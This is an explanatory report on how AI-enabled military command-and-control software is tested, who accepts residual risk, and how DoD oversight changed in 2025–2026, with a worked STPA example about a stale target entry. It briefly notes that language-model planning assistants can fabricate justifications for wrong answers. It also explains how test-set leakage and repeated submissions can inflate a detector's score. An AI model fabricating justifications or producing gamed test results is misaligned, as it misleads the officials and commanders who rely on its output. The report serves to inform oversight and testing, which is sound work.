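# Testing AI-enabled military command and control: who tests and who accepts the remaining risk

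## Command-and-control software and what testing it has to settle

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces, along with the people, procedures and software that support it. Command means setting the aim and the starting conditions, and control means adjusting them as events unfold. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that this distinction leaves open who or what performs each function, which makes it useful now that armed forces are handing some of the work to AI. Armed forces use C2 software to combine reports from many sensors, pick out objects in images, rank possible targets and draft plans. Most of it is decision support, which means it gives a human information, rankings or options and leaves the decision to them. American examples include Next Generation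 Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new command system; the Maven Smart System, which helps staffs find and manage targets; and Agent Network, a project launched in June 2026 whose AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders.

"Department of Defense", or DoD, below means the department that buys these systems, whichever title a document carries. In September 2025 President Trump authorized "Department of War" as a secondary title in correspondence and other non-statutory documents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). On July 22, 2026, the House passed a defense bill that would make the change law, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). But senators were still negotiating the annual defense bill on December 3, according to Richman's *Thune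 Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026).

### From sensor report to order

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a drone films a farm track at 09:00. A detection model trained on labeled images marks a shape in one frame as a mobile rocket launcher and attaches a confidence score. An analyst can still look at the frame and disagree.

Meanwhile, a ground radar has followed something along the same road, and a listening post has picked up a radio call from nearby. Fusion software estimates whether these reports describe one vehicle or several, then puts a single symbol on the common operating picture, the shared map that the headquarters work from. Richard and colleagues describe a naval version that combines surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarine acoustic sensors and allied reports, and also chooses which platforms to query next. They argue that this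 choice shifts part of the right to decide from the commander to the software, because the commander can only reason about what the queries bring back.

The launcher now joins a list of possible targets. Ranking software orders the list by the commander's priorities, the weapons in range and how long each target will probably stay put. A human can reorder the list, but the ranking affects what a tired officer looks at first. Planning software then proposes courses of action: fire artillery now, send an aircraft in forty minutes, or keep watching in case the launcher leads to its ammunition store. In a more ambitious scenario from Richard and colleagues, one program assigns supply, strike and intelligence-collection questions to separate AI agents and merges their answers into complete plans.

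The commander takes advice from the staff, picks an option and sends an order to an artillery battery. Observers report what happened, and the cycle begins again.

Military theorists have drawn this cycle in several ways. The best known is John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), in which the side that cycles faster gains an advantage. NATO's C2-Cycle divides the work into collecting, decision-making and effecting, organized around a connecting function. Richard and colleagues object that both models follow a single decision-maker and leave out who may authorize what and how information moves between headquarters. That omission matters for testing because, by the time the launcher reaches the commander, detection, fusion, ranking and planning software have each shaped the entry, perhaps in different headquarters, with each step building on the previous one's output. The National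 Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, gives the simplest example of the danger: a model mislabels an object that it never saw in training, and the label then informs a high-consequence targeting decision. If the 09:00 label was wrong, the commander sees a ranked target with three options attached, and very little on the screen shows that the entry began with a doubtful frame.

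### Testing, evaluation and the fielding decision

Testing generates data on how a system behaves under stated conditions, but it does not approve the system for use. Evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. The decision to field the system is based on that judgment together with operational need, cost and schedule. Richard and colleagues note that this decision typically rests with an authority outside the test organization.

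Some made-up numbers show why. Testers drive 200 vehicles past the sensors, and the test result is that the software places 12 of them more than 100 meters from their true position. If the requirement allows such errors for at most 5 percent of vehicles, the evaluation is that the software, at 6 percent, did not meet it. A careful evaluation would add that, with only 200 vehicles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 10 percent. Whether to field the software anyway is a separate question. A division that expects an attack next week and now relies on a clerk copying grid references from a radio onto a map may be better off with the software, while a division at peace can probably wait for the next version.

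The testers have no data on next week's attack, so somebody else has to make that decision. Separating the testing from the decision also protects the results, since a test team responsible for the delivery date would have a motive to interpret them too favorably. But the official who decides must then rely on a report of a trial that other people designed and ran, and can easily conclude more from it than the trial supports.

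An assurance case is one way to manage the handover. It consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. For example, the claim might be that operators will not fire on an out-of-date location, and the evidence might be a trial in which they did not. The argument has to show why the official can use a result from those operators, on that day and with that version of the software, to judge how a different unit would perform in a real fight. Richard and colleagues hold that evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as the test article, conditions, sampled points and measures each match operational reality.

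Military testing has long had two main forms. Developmental testing takes place during development, to find faults and check that the system meets its specification. Operational testing puts the system in front of typical users in realistic conditions, to see whether it works for its mission. In the Air Force's traditional sequence, a system had to pass developmental testing before it entered operational testing, and it was sent back if it failed there. The National Academies concluded that this clean division worked well for aircraft for some 70 years but fails for AI, because developers need to retrain and retest models as conditions change.

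### One hazard, from discovery to signature

Suppose the launcher drives away from the farm at 09:20. At 10:00 the target list still shows it there, and a family has come back to the house.

DoD's *MIL-STD-882E, System Safety* (2012), which the department revised in September 2023 according to the standards catalog GlobalSpec, provides the terms for this situation. A hazard is a condition that could lead to unintended death, injury, damage or loss. Here the hazard is that the list can show an old position as though it were current. The mishap, or unintended event, would be the shell landing on the house. Destroying the launcher and its crew would not be a mishap, since the commander meant to do it. The standard also requires programs to consider potential effects on the public, not only on a force's own troops.

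A mitigation is an action that eliminates the hazard or, failing that, makes the mishap less severe or less likely. Developers could have the software delete any entry that no sensor has refreshed for 15 minutes, or display the age of each entry in red. The unit could adopt a rule that nobody fires without a fresh sighting. MIL-STD-882E ranks mitigations from most to least effective: designs that remove the hazard, other design changes, engineered features such as the automatic deletion, warnings such as the red display, and finally procedures and training. The standard says to avoid relying on procedures and training alone where a mishap could kill. In decision support, "a human checks every recommendation" is, on a plain reading, a procedure, and so belongs to the weakest class of mitigation.

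Even with the deletion, the red display and the firing rule in place, a sensor with a faulty clock may stamp an old report as new, or a tractor may park where the launcher stood and refresh the entry. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all planned mitigations are in place. Risk acceptance is a named authority's documented decision to proceed with that risk. MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as the risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so test results alone cannot establish that a risk is acceptable, and an official has to decide.

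The timing of that decision has changed. The previous edition of the standard used the term "residual mishap risk", which the 2012 edition dropped. According to slides from a conference of the NDIA, the US defense industry's association, the department began in March 2007 to require acceptance before any exposure of people to a known hazard, whereas the older concept had called for acceptance only once. "Residual risk" is still a useful term, but there can be several residual risks over a system's life. Someone must accept the risk of a trial before soldiers take part in it, and the later decision to field the system needs a separate acceptance.

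### Why decision support is hard to test

Engineers can check a radar by flying an aircraft at a known distance. A target list gives them less to hold on to.

For one thing, the harm passes through a human decision. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University treats the human and the machine as a single system whose capabilities and limits depend on context. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias can make overall results worse even when the software improves. Suppose the software misplaces 6 vehicles in every 100 and wary operators catch 5 of the 6, so one wrong location gets through. The next version misplaces only 3, but the operators come to trust it and stop checking, so all 3 get through. A test of the software alone would show that errors had halved. The Center for a New American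 Security (CNAS, 2025) cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.

The DoD (2024) manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, whether they recognize and react to unexpected behavior, and how effective the human-machine team is. This requires trials with real operators. Such trials take longer than running a model on a file of images, and their results depend on who the operators were and how they had trained.

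Testers can check detection against a known answer because they parked the launchers themselves. If the software flags 50 objects as launchers and 40 of them are, its precision is 80 percent. If the test area held 60 launchers, its recall is 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. Nobody has such an answer key for the ranking. Two experienced staffs may disagree about whether the launcher should rank above a bridge that the enemy will probably need tomorrow. The outcome will not show who was right, since either a sound or a reckless decision can succeed or fail. CSET distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. Some uncertainty about what an enemy will do cannot be eliminated.

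Testers can ask a panel of officers to grade the software's plans. The grades are a useful measure of agreement with the panel, but a good plan that no officer on the panel would have thought of would score poorly. Dividing effectiveness into separate criteria only partly solves this problem. Richard and colleagues list eight criteria of effective command and control, and a tester can time some of them, such as whether decisions come within the required time. Another is decision quality, which they describe as the "appropriateness and correctness of decisions", and to measure it the tester must again ask who decides what is correct.

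Conditions in war also differ from those in the trial. The National Academies say that deployed models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data and to behave in unanticipated ways. CSET adds that combat data are scarce and that deception, among other things, skews the data commanders do have. An enemy who works out what the detector responds to will build decoys to match. The DoD manual addresses this with an independent test dataset that testers withhold from the developers and that includes examples unlike the training data. This guards against a model that has merely learned its training set, but testers can include only the kinds of unfamiliar examples they have thought of.

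As issued in December 2024, the manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because procedures for testing them had not matured. It therefore excludes planning assistants built on large language models, even though, according to CSET, these systems can confidently present incorrect information and fabricate justifications for it.

### Three kinds of risk

A stale location can reach the commander by several routes, and a different person answers for each.

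Perhaps the designers never displayed the age of an entry. That would create a safety risk, which is the chance that the system, as built, contributes to unintended death, injury or damage. In the United States, acquisition officials accept this risk. A briefing in the NDIA (2014) conference papers quotes the policy of the time. The program manager, who is responsible for buying and delivering the system, accepted the lower levels of risk under that policy, and more senior acquisition officials accepted the higher ones. MIL-STD-882E requires a user representative to concur formally before anyone accepts a risk in the top two of the standard's four levels.

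An intruder might also have rewritten the time stamps so that a 40-minute-old position looks current. This is a cybersecurity risk. An authorizing official accepts the risk of running the system on a military network and grants an authority to operate, a formal permission that often has conditions and an end date. The risk also depends on people. The excerpted DoD instruction on test and evaluation (2023) requires cybersecurity tests during operational testing to include representative users and a realistic environment, which may include network defenders and the help desk.

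Even when the software works as designed and nobody has tampered with it, a commander can take an operational risk, which is the risk that relying on the system in a particular fight poses to the mission, friendly troops and civilians. For example, the list may show that the launcher's position is 14 minutes old, with the age in red, and the commander may fire anyway because the launcher will escape if the battery waits. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use decision support.

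No one person signs for all of this, partly because no one knows enough. The program manager cannot foresee the conditions of combat, and the commander has neither the design documents nor the time to redo a hazard analysis. The acceptances also differ in scope and duration. A safety acceptance covers the risk of an event, such as a trial or fielding, and MIL-STD-882E defines that risk for a specified configuration of hardware and software. An authority to operate applies to a system on a network, usually until a set date. A commander's decision may apply for only an hour. A software patch that closes a security hole might also change how the target list handles time stamps. The official who approves the patch for the network does not, by doing so, accept the new safety risk or tell the commander about it.

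## Who does the testing

The launcher detector from the farm-track example would have testers at two companies, a purchasing office, several government test organizations and the unit that will use the software. Two Department of Defense (DoD) documents, which both took effect on December 9, 2024, set most of the rules for these testers. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) covers operational testing of the systems the department buys, and DoD Manual 5000.101, on AI-enabled systems, adds requirements for machine learning.

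### The developer and the integrator

The model developer trains the detector and is the first to test it. Its engineers have the training images, the model's internal parameters and the record of every failed attempt, so they know the model better than anyone who tests it later. They also know how much chance affected the result. Training is partly random, and according to the DoD manual, several training runs on the same data may produce different models, so a test score applies only to the trained version that was tested. The developer answers to its own management and, through a contract, to the government. It has no say in the fielding decision, but it can keep government testers from examining the model's internals unless the contract gives them that right.

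The system integrator, which may be a different company from the model's developer, connects the model to sensors, maps, networks and other models. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Anthropic was the developer and Palantir was the integrator.

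The integrator tests whether the components work together, and can do so from interface specifications and system logs without seeing the developer's training data. Components that perform well separately can still perform poorly as a system. If the detector labels 90 percent of vehicles correctly, the fusion software places 90 percent of them correctly, and the errors are unrelated, only 81 percent of the entries on the map have both the right label and the right location. Integration can also alter a model, for instance when engineers compress it to fit the computer in a command vehicle. Under the DoD manual, testers should take such changes into account. The integrator reports to the program manager and can delay a delivery but not approve it.

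The Department of Defense instruction allows contractor employees, including both companies' staff, to take part in operational testing only to the extent that they will operate, maintain or support the system in real missions. An engineer who quietly restarts a frozen server during a trial would make the software look more reliable than it will be for a unit without one.

### The program manager and the developmental testers

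The program manager runs few tests but strongly influences what others can test. The manager finds the money and time for testing and sets up the group that plans it, which includes testers, users, safety officers, statisticians and AI specialists. The manager must also make sure that operational testers can get the training data and the model's technical specifications. Because the manager has to confirm that a system is ready before operational testing begins, he or she can hold it back. But the manager also has an incentive not to, since every added test uses up budget and schedule that he or she has to defend. The milestone decision authority, who ranks above the program manager, decides whether the program moves to its next stage.

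Developmental testers are government teams that look for faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply. They work from the developer's results, test data they share with the developer, and their own trials. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), these teams can no longer test many AI components comprehensively because outputs are hard to predict, a small change in the input can alter them, and the system's configuration keeps changing during the tests. The guidebook advises test teams to join at the start of development and help write testable requirements. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to show that software stays within stated limits.

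These testers' power to block a program varies. For one category of major programs, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering must approve the developmental test strategy. For other programs under developmental oversight, the Under Secretary only advises the milestone decision authority, based on an independent analysis of the test data, and the authority can decide to proceed despite a bad developmental test result.

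### The operational test agency and the Director

An operational test agency reports to the head of its military service or defense agency, not to the program manager. It tests the whole system, including its trained operators, on realistic missions with the jamming, cyberattacks and decoys an enemy might use. The agency gathers its own data in the field and can reuse data from earlier tests if the data pass a formal review. It writes a plan and a report for every test event and determines whether the system is effective and suitable for its mission.

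The agency cannot forbid fielding, but it can reject some of the evidence. A program may want to replace part of an expensive field trial with a simulation. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the agency accredits simulations used to judge effectiveness, and results from a simulation it refuses to accredit do not count.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this testing for the whole department. Congress created the post in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an air-defense gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) to the Secretary of Defense. The Director reports to the Secretary and Congress and is outside the chain of officials who buy weapons.

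The Director does not run the trials, but for programs on the office's oversight list, the Department of Defense instruction requires the Director to approve the plan and the resources before any operational test begins. Testers also need the Director's agreement to change an approved plan, and if they lose required data, the test stays incomplete unless the Director waives the requirement. The Director's staff analyze the results separately from the test agency, and the Director sends an independent report to the Secretary, the milestone decision authority and the congressional defense committees.

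The Director cannot use these powers to veto fielding, because the acquisition official only has to consider the Director's report. But the Director can cause delay by rejecting a test plan. This holds up the initial operational test, which the instruction requires to support the decision to fully deploy a software program. If a program is not on the list, the test agency still tests it, but the Director neither approves the plan nor sends Congress a separate report.

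### The Chief Digital and AI Office and the operators

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes guidance on testing AI and helps build common tools for it. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, describes CDAO as setting policy and the services and agencies as carrying it out. As of February 2026, CDAO had received reports of 378 AI projects from across the department, but the DoD manual gives it no right to approve a program's test plan. CDAO reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when the department reassigned it to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees developmental testing.

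Guidance from offices that cannot block a project has had mixed results. GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to give a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the principles come from a memo rather than a department instruction. The division that promotes them had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

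Lack of authority was also a problem within the services. In 2023 the National Academies found that nobody in the Air Force below its Secretary and chief of staff had the authority to change how the whole service tested AI.

Operators are the last group to test the system, though user representatives sit in the planning group from the start. During a trial, operators work with what the fielded system would show them and have no answer key. They report to their own commanders, while the test team records what they do. They have little formal power to block a system, since it comes only through the user representative, who must agree before the more serious safety risks are accepted. They have much more informal power, because a staff that distrusts the target list can ignore it.

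### Four datasets and a trusted agent

These parties differ more in their access to data than in their titles. The DoD manual divides the data for an AI model into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who sees it | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Developers, with access for operational testers | Real data, synthetic data or both |
| Validation | Checking progress and adjusting the settings that control learning | Developers, with access for testers through the contract | Examples from the same population as the training data |
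| Test | Measuring the finished model | Developers and testers | Possibly the same population again |
| Independent test | Judging operational performance | Testers, but never the developers | Realistic scenarios, faulty inputs, and both familiar and unfamiliar examples |

When the developer and the government share the ordinary test set, they can investigate differences in their results more easily. If the developer measures 85 percent and the government 78 percent on the same images, they can look for a difference in software or setup without first arguing about whose images were harder. But developers who can see a test set can fit a model to it, on purpose or by accident, so the manual keeps the independent set away from them.

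A leak from the independent set into the training data can let a detector pass when it should fail. Suppose the set has 200 images, the requirement is 80 percent correct, and the detector would label only 70 percent of fresh images correctly. Someone at the developer receives 80 of the 200 images in a mislabeled folder and adds them to the training data. The model memorizes them and labels all 80 correctly. It labels 70 percent of the other 120 correctly, which is 84 images. The total is 164 out of 200, or 82 percent, so the detector passes. The official who reads the report expects about 18 wrong labels per 100 vehicles, but the unit will get about 30.

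Even if nobody copies an image, a score can rise by chance if the developer submits 20 versions against the same 200 images and keeps the best one. If all 20 versions were truly 70 percent accurate and made unrelated errors, the best would score about 76 percent. Real versions of a model share many errors, so the gain would usually be smaller, but it is still a good reason to limit how often anyone runs new versions against the withheld set. Near-copies of images can also raise the score. The manual forbids any "common instance" between the independent set and the others. Two frames filmed a second apart on the same drone flight are arguably different instances, yet a model that has memorized one will probably recognize the other.

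A trusted agent therefore has to know what is in all the sets and keep them apart. The program manager appoints the agent, who helps the test organizations identify, build and maintain the test data. The operational testers then coordinate with the agent to hold back the independent set.

The manual does not define "trusted agent" or require the agent to be independent of the program manager or the contractor, which weakens the arrangement. A government laboratory with no stake in the program could do the job well, but a consultant who hopes for more work from the same program office would have a reason to be lenient. The manual is also imprecise when it tells testers to withhold "the test datasets", because it has already told them to share the ordinary test set with developers. The instruction only makes sense if it refers to the independent set.

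### What covers language models

These rules suit a model that learns from labeled examples to sort images into known classes. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This is a little inconsistent, because the manual also requires test plans to account for hallucinations, which its glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

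According to the manual, the department will update it once procedures mature. The department had not done so by July 2026, when the Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the original date and no changes. It had added other test rules in the meantime, including a manual on developmental testing for cybersecurity in February 2026.

The 2025 guidebook for developmental testers leaves the testing of generative AI to future releases. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no newer edition between February 2025 and April 2026. The Chief Digital and AI Office has been working on guidance for generative AI. According to Military Times, its officials told GAO that this work was one of the priorities that kept the department's Responsible AI Working Council from meeting between late 2024 and August 2025.

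If the Department of Defense buys a planning assistant built on a language model through the normal acquisition system, the department's general instruction still calls for operational testing, and a separate manual on software also applies. But testers lack a method for this kind of model. They need to know how to build a withheld test for free-text answers, who should grade the answers, and how many times to ask the same question when the replies vary. Meanwhile, according to War on the Rocks, the department's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, within 30 days of their release. Test teams will often have to develop their methods during testing.

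### The 2025 cut to the Director's office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), that limited the office to 30 civilian positions, with no more than one senior executive, and 15 military personnel. It also ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth said he was acting because an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, outside the office's legal duties, that slowed the delivery of weapons to the forces. He put the saving at more than $300 million a year.

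The size of the cut depends on the starting count. Warren's letter cites GAO for a fall from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30. The unit-by-unit rows of the table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that a defense official, at the time of the order, described a reduction of more than half from 94 personnel, 82 of them civilians. These figures probably mix authorized positions with filled ones. By any of these counts, the office lost more than 60 percent of its civilians at the low point and then regained some.

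The recovery was uneven. In GAO's table, the cyber unit fell from 10 positions to 5 and then rose to 9, while the land and expeditionary warfare unit fell from 19 to 4 and had reached only 5 by January 2026. The office also closed two directorates, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). One had covered "net-centric", space and missile-defense systems, and the other strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Judging by their names, these directorates were the most likely to have had expertise on networked command software and AI.

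The oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. In the four years before the cut, it had stayed between 237 and 266. GAO found that some programs were removed because they had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. The totals do not show how many of the programs were command-and-control systems. Military Times reported that, as of February 2026, the list included 15 of the roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route for prototypes and early fielding.

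Critics objected at once. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging". *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, presents former senior defense officials as more worried about losing an independent check than pleased by the prospect of faster fielding. The most detailed reply is the August 2026 letter from Warren's office, which draws on GAO's interviews. Staff who remained told GAO that they had taken on more programs, including some in fields they did not know. The office had also lost standing with the military leaders of weapon programs because senior executives had been removed. GAO concluded that the changes raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

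Hegseth argues more broadly that delay is also dangerous. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in a November 2025 speech about the wider overhaul of weapons buying. This is a serious argument for a division that expects an attack next week. But it supports fielding a system despite its known faults, and is much less persuasive as a reason to have fewer people looking for faults. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of an undetected problem reaching the field. That is only partly reassuring, because undocumented shortfalls are hard to count.

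Congress has partly resisted the reorganization. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. Legislators also asked for a report on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not delivered it by May 2026.

The public can now see less of the work. On July 30, 2026, Director Amy Henninger restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This concern is plausible, particularly for command networks. Warren's office replied that the law requires a public, unclassified version. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group,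 put copies of the reports and oversight lists in its own archive.

### Access and distance

An outside tester who receives only the finished software can feed it images and count the errors, but explaining them requires knowing what data the model was trained on. If a detector fails on images with snow, the tester can check whether the training data included any. The DoD manual therefore has test organizations help shape contracts so that the government gets the developer's datasets, model architecture, trained parameters and training methods, in enough detail to check the developer's own results. If the program office leaves those rights out of the contract, testers must ask the company for them after it has already made the sale.

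Vendors' own scores are a weak substitute for independent testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a company can choose which benchmark to report and tune its model for it beforehand. The score may be accurate for the version on the company's own servers, but it is a much poorer guide to how a compressed version will perform when it is connected to Army sensors and a tired officer is reading the output.

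Testers may find it harder to get access to general-purpose language models. On May 1, 2026, the department raised the number of frontier-model vendors authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to War on the Rocks. More competition should help the department insist on access. But a company that mainly sells one model to many customers has strong reasons to guard the model's parameters and training data, and testers also have more models to examine.

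Embedded testers, who work beside the developers from the start, avoid much of this problem. They see failures that never reach a formal report, and they can ask for a repair while it is still cheap. Both the guidebook and the instruction encourage embedding testers, and the instruction also has operational test agencies observe contractors' tests. But a tester who has spent a year helping to fix a detector may come to share the team's hopes for it and find it hard to write that it failed.

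Testers' independence from the developer matters much more when they report whether a system is good enough than when they look for faults, which the developer generally wants to find too. The best compromise is probably to let testers work closely with developers to find faults, then have people who took no part in that work run the final test on data the developers have never seen. The current rules allow this, but it requires enough staff for both roles and money to collect and label the withheld data.

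An office independent of the program can still depend on a contractor for access to test data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, manages the department's central collection of raw test data. After Hegseth's order ended contractor support, the Director's staff had no access to that collection for about two months, according to GAO findings quoted by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. GAO has since raised with Congress the question of whether the department needs its own data repository.

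## Finding hazards before a trial

A trial tests only the conditions that someone thought to set up. If nobody suspects that a target list can become outdated, no tester will move a launcher on the list during a run, and the trial will produce no data on that hazard. The search for hazards therefore has to start on paper, before the trial.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method for finding hazards. Analysts examine the commands and feedback that pass between people and machines and ask how each could lead to harm. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and trace the scenarios that could cause them. The launcher at the farm can illustrate all four. The system in this example consists of software that ranks targets, the commander who receives the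 rankings, the staff, the sensors and an artillery battery. All times and numbers in the example are hypothetical.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The team might list harm to civilians, harm to friendly troops, and failure of the mission because the launcher escapes and fires. Mission failure belongs on the list because, without it, software that never recommends a strike would count as the safest product.

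In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. It must also be something that the designers or operators can control. The family's return to the house does not qualify, because no engineer controls where a family goes. The team might settle on three hazards:

- H-1: The force directs fire at a place that the target has left.
- H-2: The force leaves a launcher free to fire when it could have stopped it.
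- H-3: The force directs fire without a current estimate of who is within the blast area.

This usage is narrower than in MIL-STD-882E, under which the out-of-date entry on the target list was a hazard. Leveson and Thomas would call the entry a cause. They advise against naming components at this stage, because a team that starts from "the list is out of date" can easily miss causes that don't involve the list. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the force must direct fire only at the target's present position".

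### The control loop

The commander, at the top of the loop, tells the ranking software which kinds of target matter most, and approves, holds or cancels strikes. The battery carries out those orders. The physical process that everyone is trying to control is at the bottom of the loop, where a launcher moves and shells land.

Information travels the other way. The drone and the radar send data to the fusion software, the ranking software turns its output into a list, and the commander reads the list along with reports from the battery and observers. The ranking software can also issue one command, which sends the drone back for another look.

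Every controller in the loop, human or machine, acts on an internal picture of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. At 10:00, for example, the commander believes the launcher is at the farm. According to Leveson and Thomas, many accidents begin when a process model no longer matches the actual situation.

The ranked list counts as feedback because the commander has authority over the software. That label can make the list look more passive than it is. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Mislabelling an arrow does little harm to the analysis, because a later step covers bad feedback as well as bad commands.

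Drawing the loop can expose a flaw before the analysis itself begins. Suppose developers have added the automatic deletion after 15 minutes. The commander approves a strike at 09:15, the drone last sees the launcher at 09:18, and the entry disappears from the commander's screen at 09:33. But the diagram has no arrow from the list to the battery, so the battery isn't told. If it needs until 09:40 to get into position, it will fire at a target that the software has already deleted.

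### Unsafe control actions

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it should not, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or apply it for too long. For the target-ranking system, the team could derive at least these five unsafe control actions (UCAs):

| How the command goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
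| Not given | UCA-1: The commander does not approve a strike while the launcher is at the listed position, preparing to fire and away from civilians | H-2 |
| Wrongly given | UCA-2: The commander approves a strike on the farm when the launcher has already left | H-1 |
| Wrong time or order | UCA-3: The commander approves a strike before the staff has redone the civilian-harm estimate for a larger munition | H-3 |
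| Stopped too soon or applied too long | UCA-4: The commander's permission to fire stays in force after the launcher has left | H-1 |
| Not given | UCA-5: The ranking software does not send the drone back when no sensor has confirmed the position for 10 minutes | H-1, H-2 |

UCA-3 draws on a scenario by Rosen and Anderson-Samways in which a target is preparing to move. An analyst asks the software for new options that use only the aircraft already overhead, but those aircraft carry a munition with a larger blast radius. An approval that was sound for the original munition may be unsafe for this one.

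The wording follows a fixed pattern: who gives the command, how it goes wrong, which command it is, in what context, and which hazard it can cause. The context has to be the true state of the world, not anyone's belief about it. Writing "The commander approves a strike because the list is wrong" would build one cause into the description and make the team less likely to look for others.

Leveson and Thomas would keep UCA-2 even though the software already deletes old entries, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may not work in every situation. They also call the four categories provably complete, but a tired team can still leave a row of the table empty.

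### Tracing one unsafe approval

For UCA-2, the analysts work backward from the commander's approval and ask what could have led to it. In one possible scenario, the launcher leaves at 09:20, two minutes after the drone last saw it. At 09:21 the headquarters shuts down its data link for an hour so that the enemy cannot locate it by its radio emissions. The screen keeps the last list it received, as its designers intended, so that the staff can go on working. But the server calculates the age of each entry, so the age on the screen stays at three minutes. The server deletes the entry at 09:33, but the headquarters does not receive the deletion. At 10:00 the commander reads "3 minutes" and approves the strike over a field telephone, although the sighting is 42 minutes old.

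No component failed in this example. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a control loop can produce an unsafe control action and a loss even when every component operates properly.

Other causes lead to the same approval. The commander may see the correct age in red and ignore it because most of the list is red on a busy morning. The unit's rule may require a "fresh" sighting without defining the word. Or a higher headquarters may have ordered the staff to clear the list by noon. Such pressure can change how people treat the software's output. Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* reports that some observers argue a directive to strike as many targets in Gaza as possible, as quickly as possible, left people less able to consider all sources of information. Analysts who write "human error" here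 will miss causes the organization could remove.

STPA also covers safe commands that never take effect. For example, a commander may cancel a strike in time, but the order does not reach the battery because the telephone line is busy.

Each cause has a different possible fix. The screen could calculate ages from its own clock and put a warning across the whole list when updates stop. The permission to fire could expire after 10 minutes unless someone renews it, which would also deal with UCA-4.

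### Turning the scenario into a test

After the analysis, testers can set up a situation they would probably not have thought of before. They park a stand-in launcher at a surveyed spot and wait for it to appear on the list. The headquarters shuts down its data link, and a driver moves the vehicle. Forty minutes later, the exercise controllers press the staff for a decision. Testers run this 30 times, mixed with 30 runs in which the vehicle stays put and the link works, and don't tell the staff which kind of run they are in.

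The pass criterion could have three parts. The screen must mark the old entry as stale within 15 minutes of the last sighting in every run. No approval to fire at the abandoned position may reach the battery in any run. When the launcher really is there, the staff must approve at least 27 of the 30 strikes within five minutes. Without the third part, a display that led the staff to refuse every strike would pass, and the designers would have replaced H-1 with H-2.

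Even if the staff made no wrong approvals in 30 independent runs, the true rate of wrong approvals could still plausibly be as high as 10 percent. Engineers can easily check the screen's warning thousands of times on a bench, but testing how a staff responds to it requires runs with people.

### Failure-by-failure analysis

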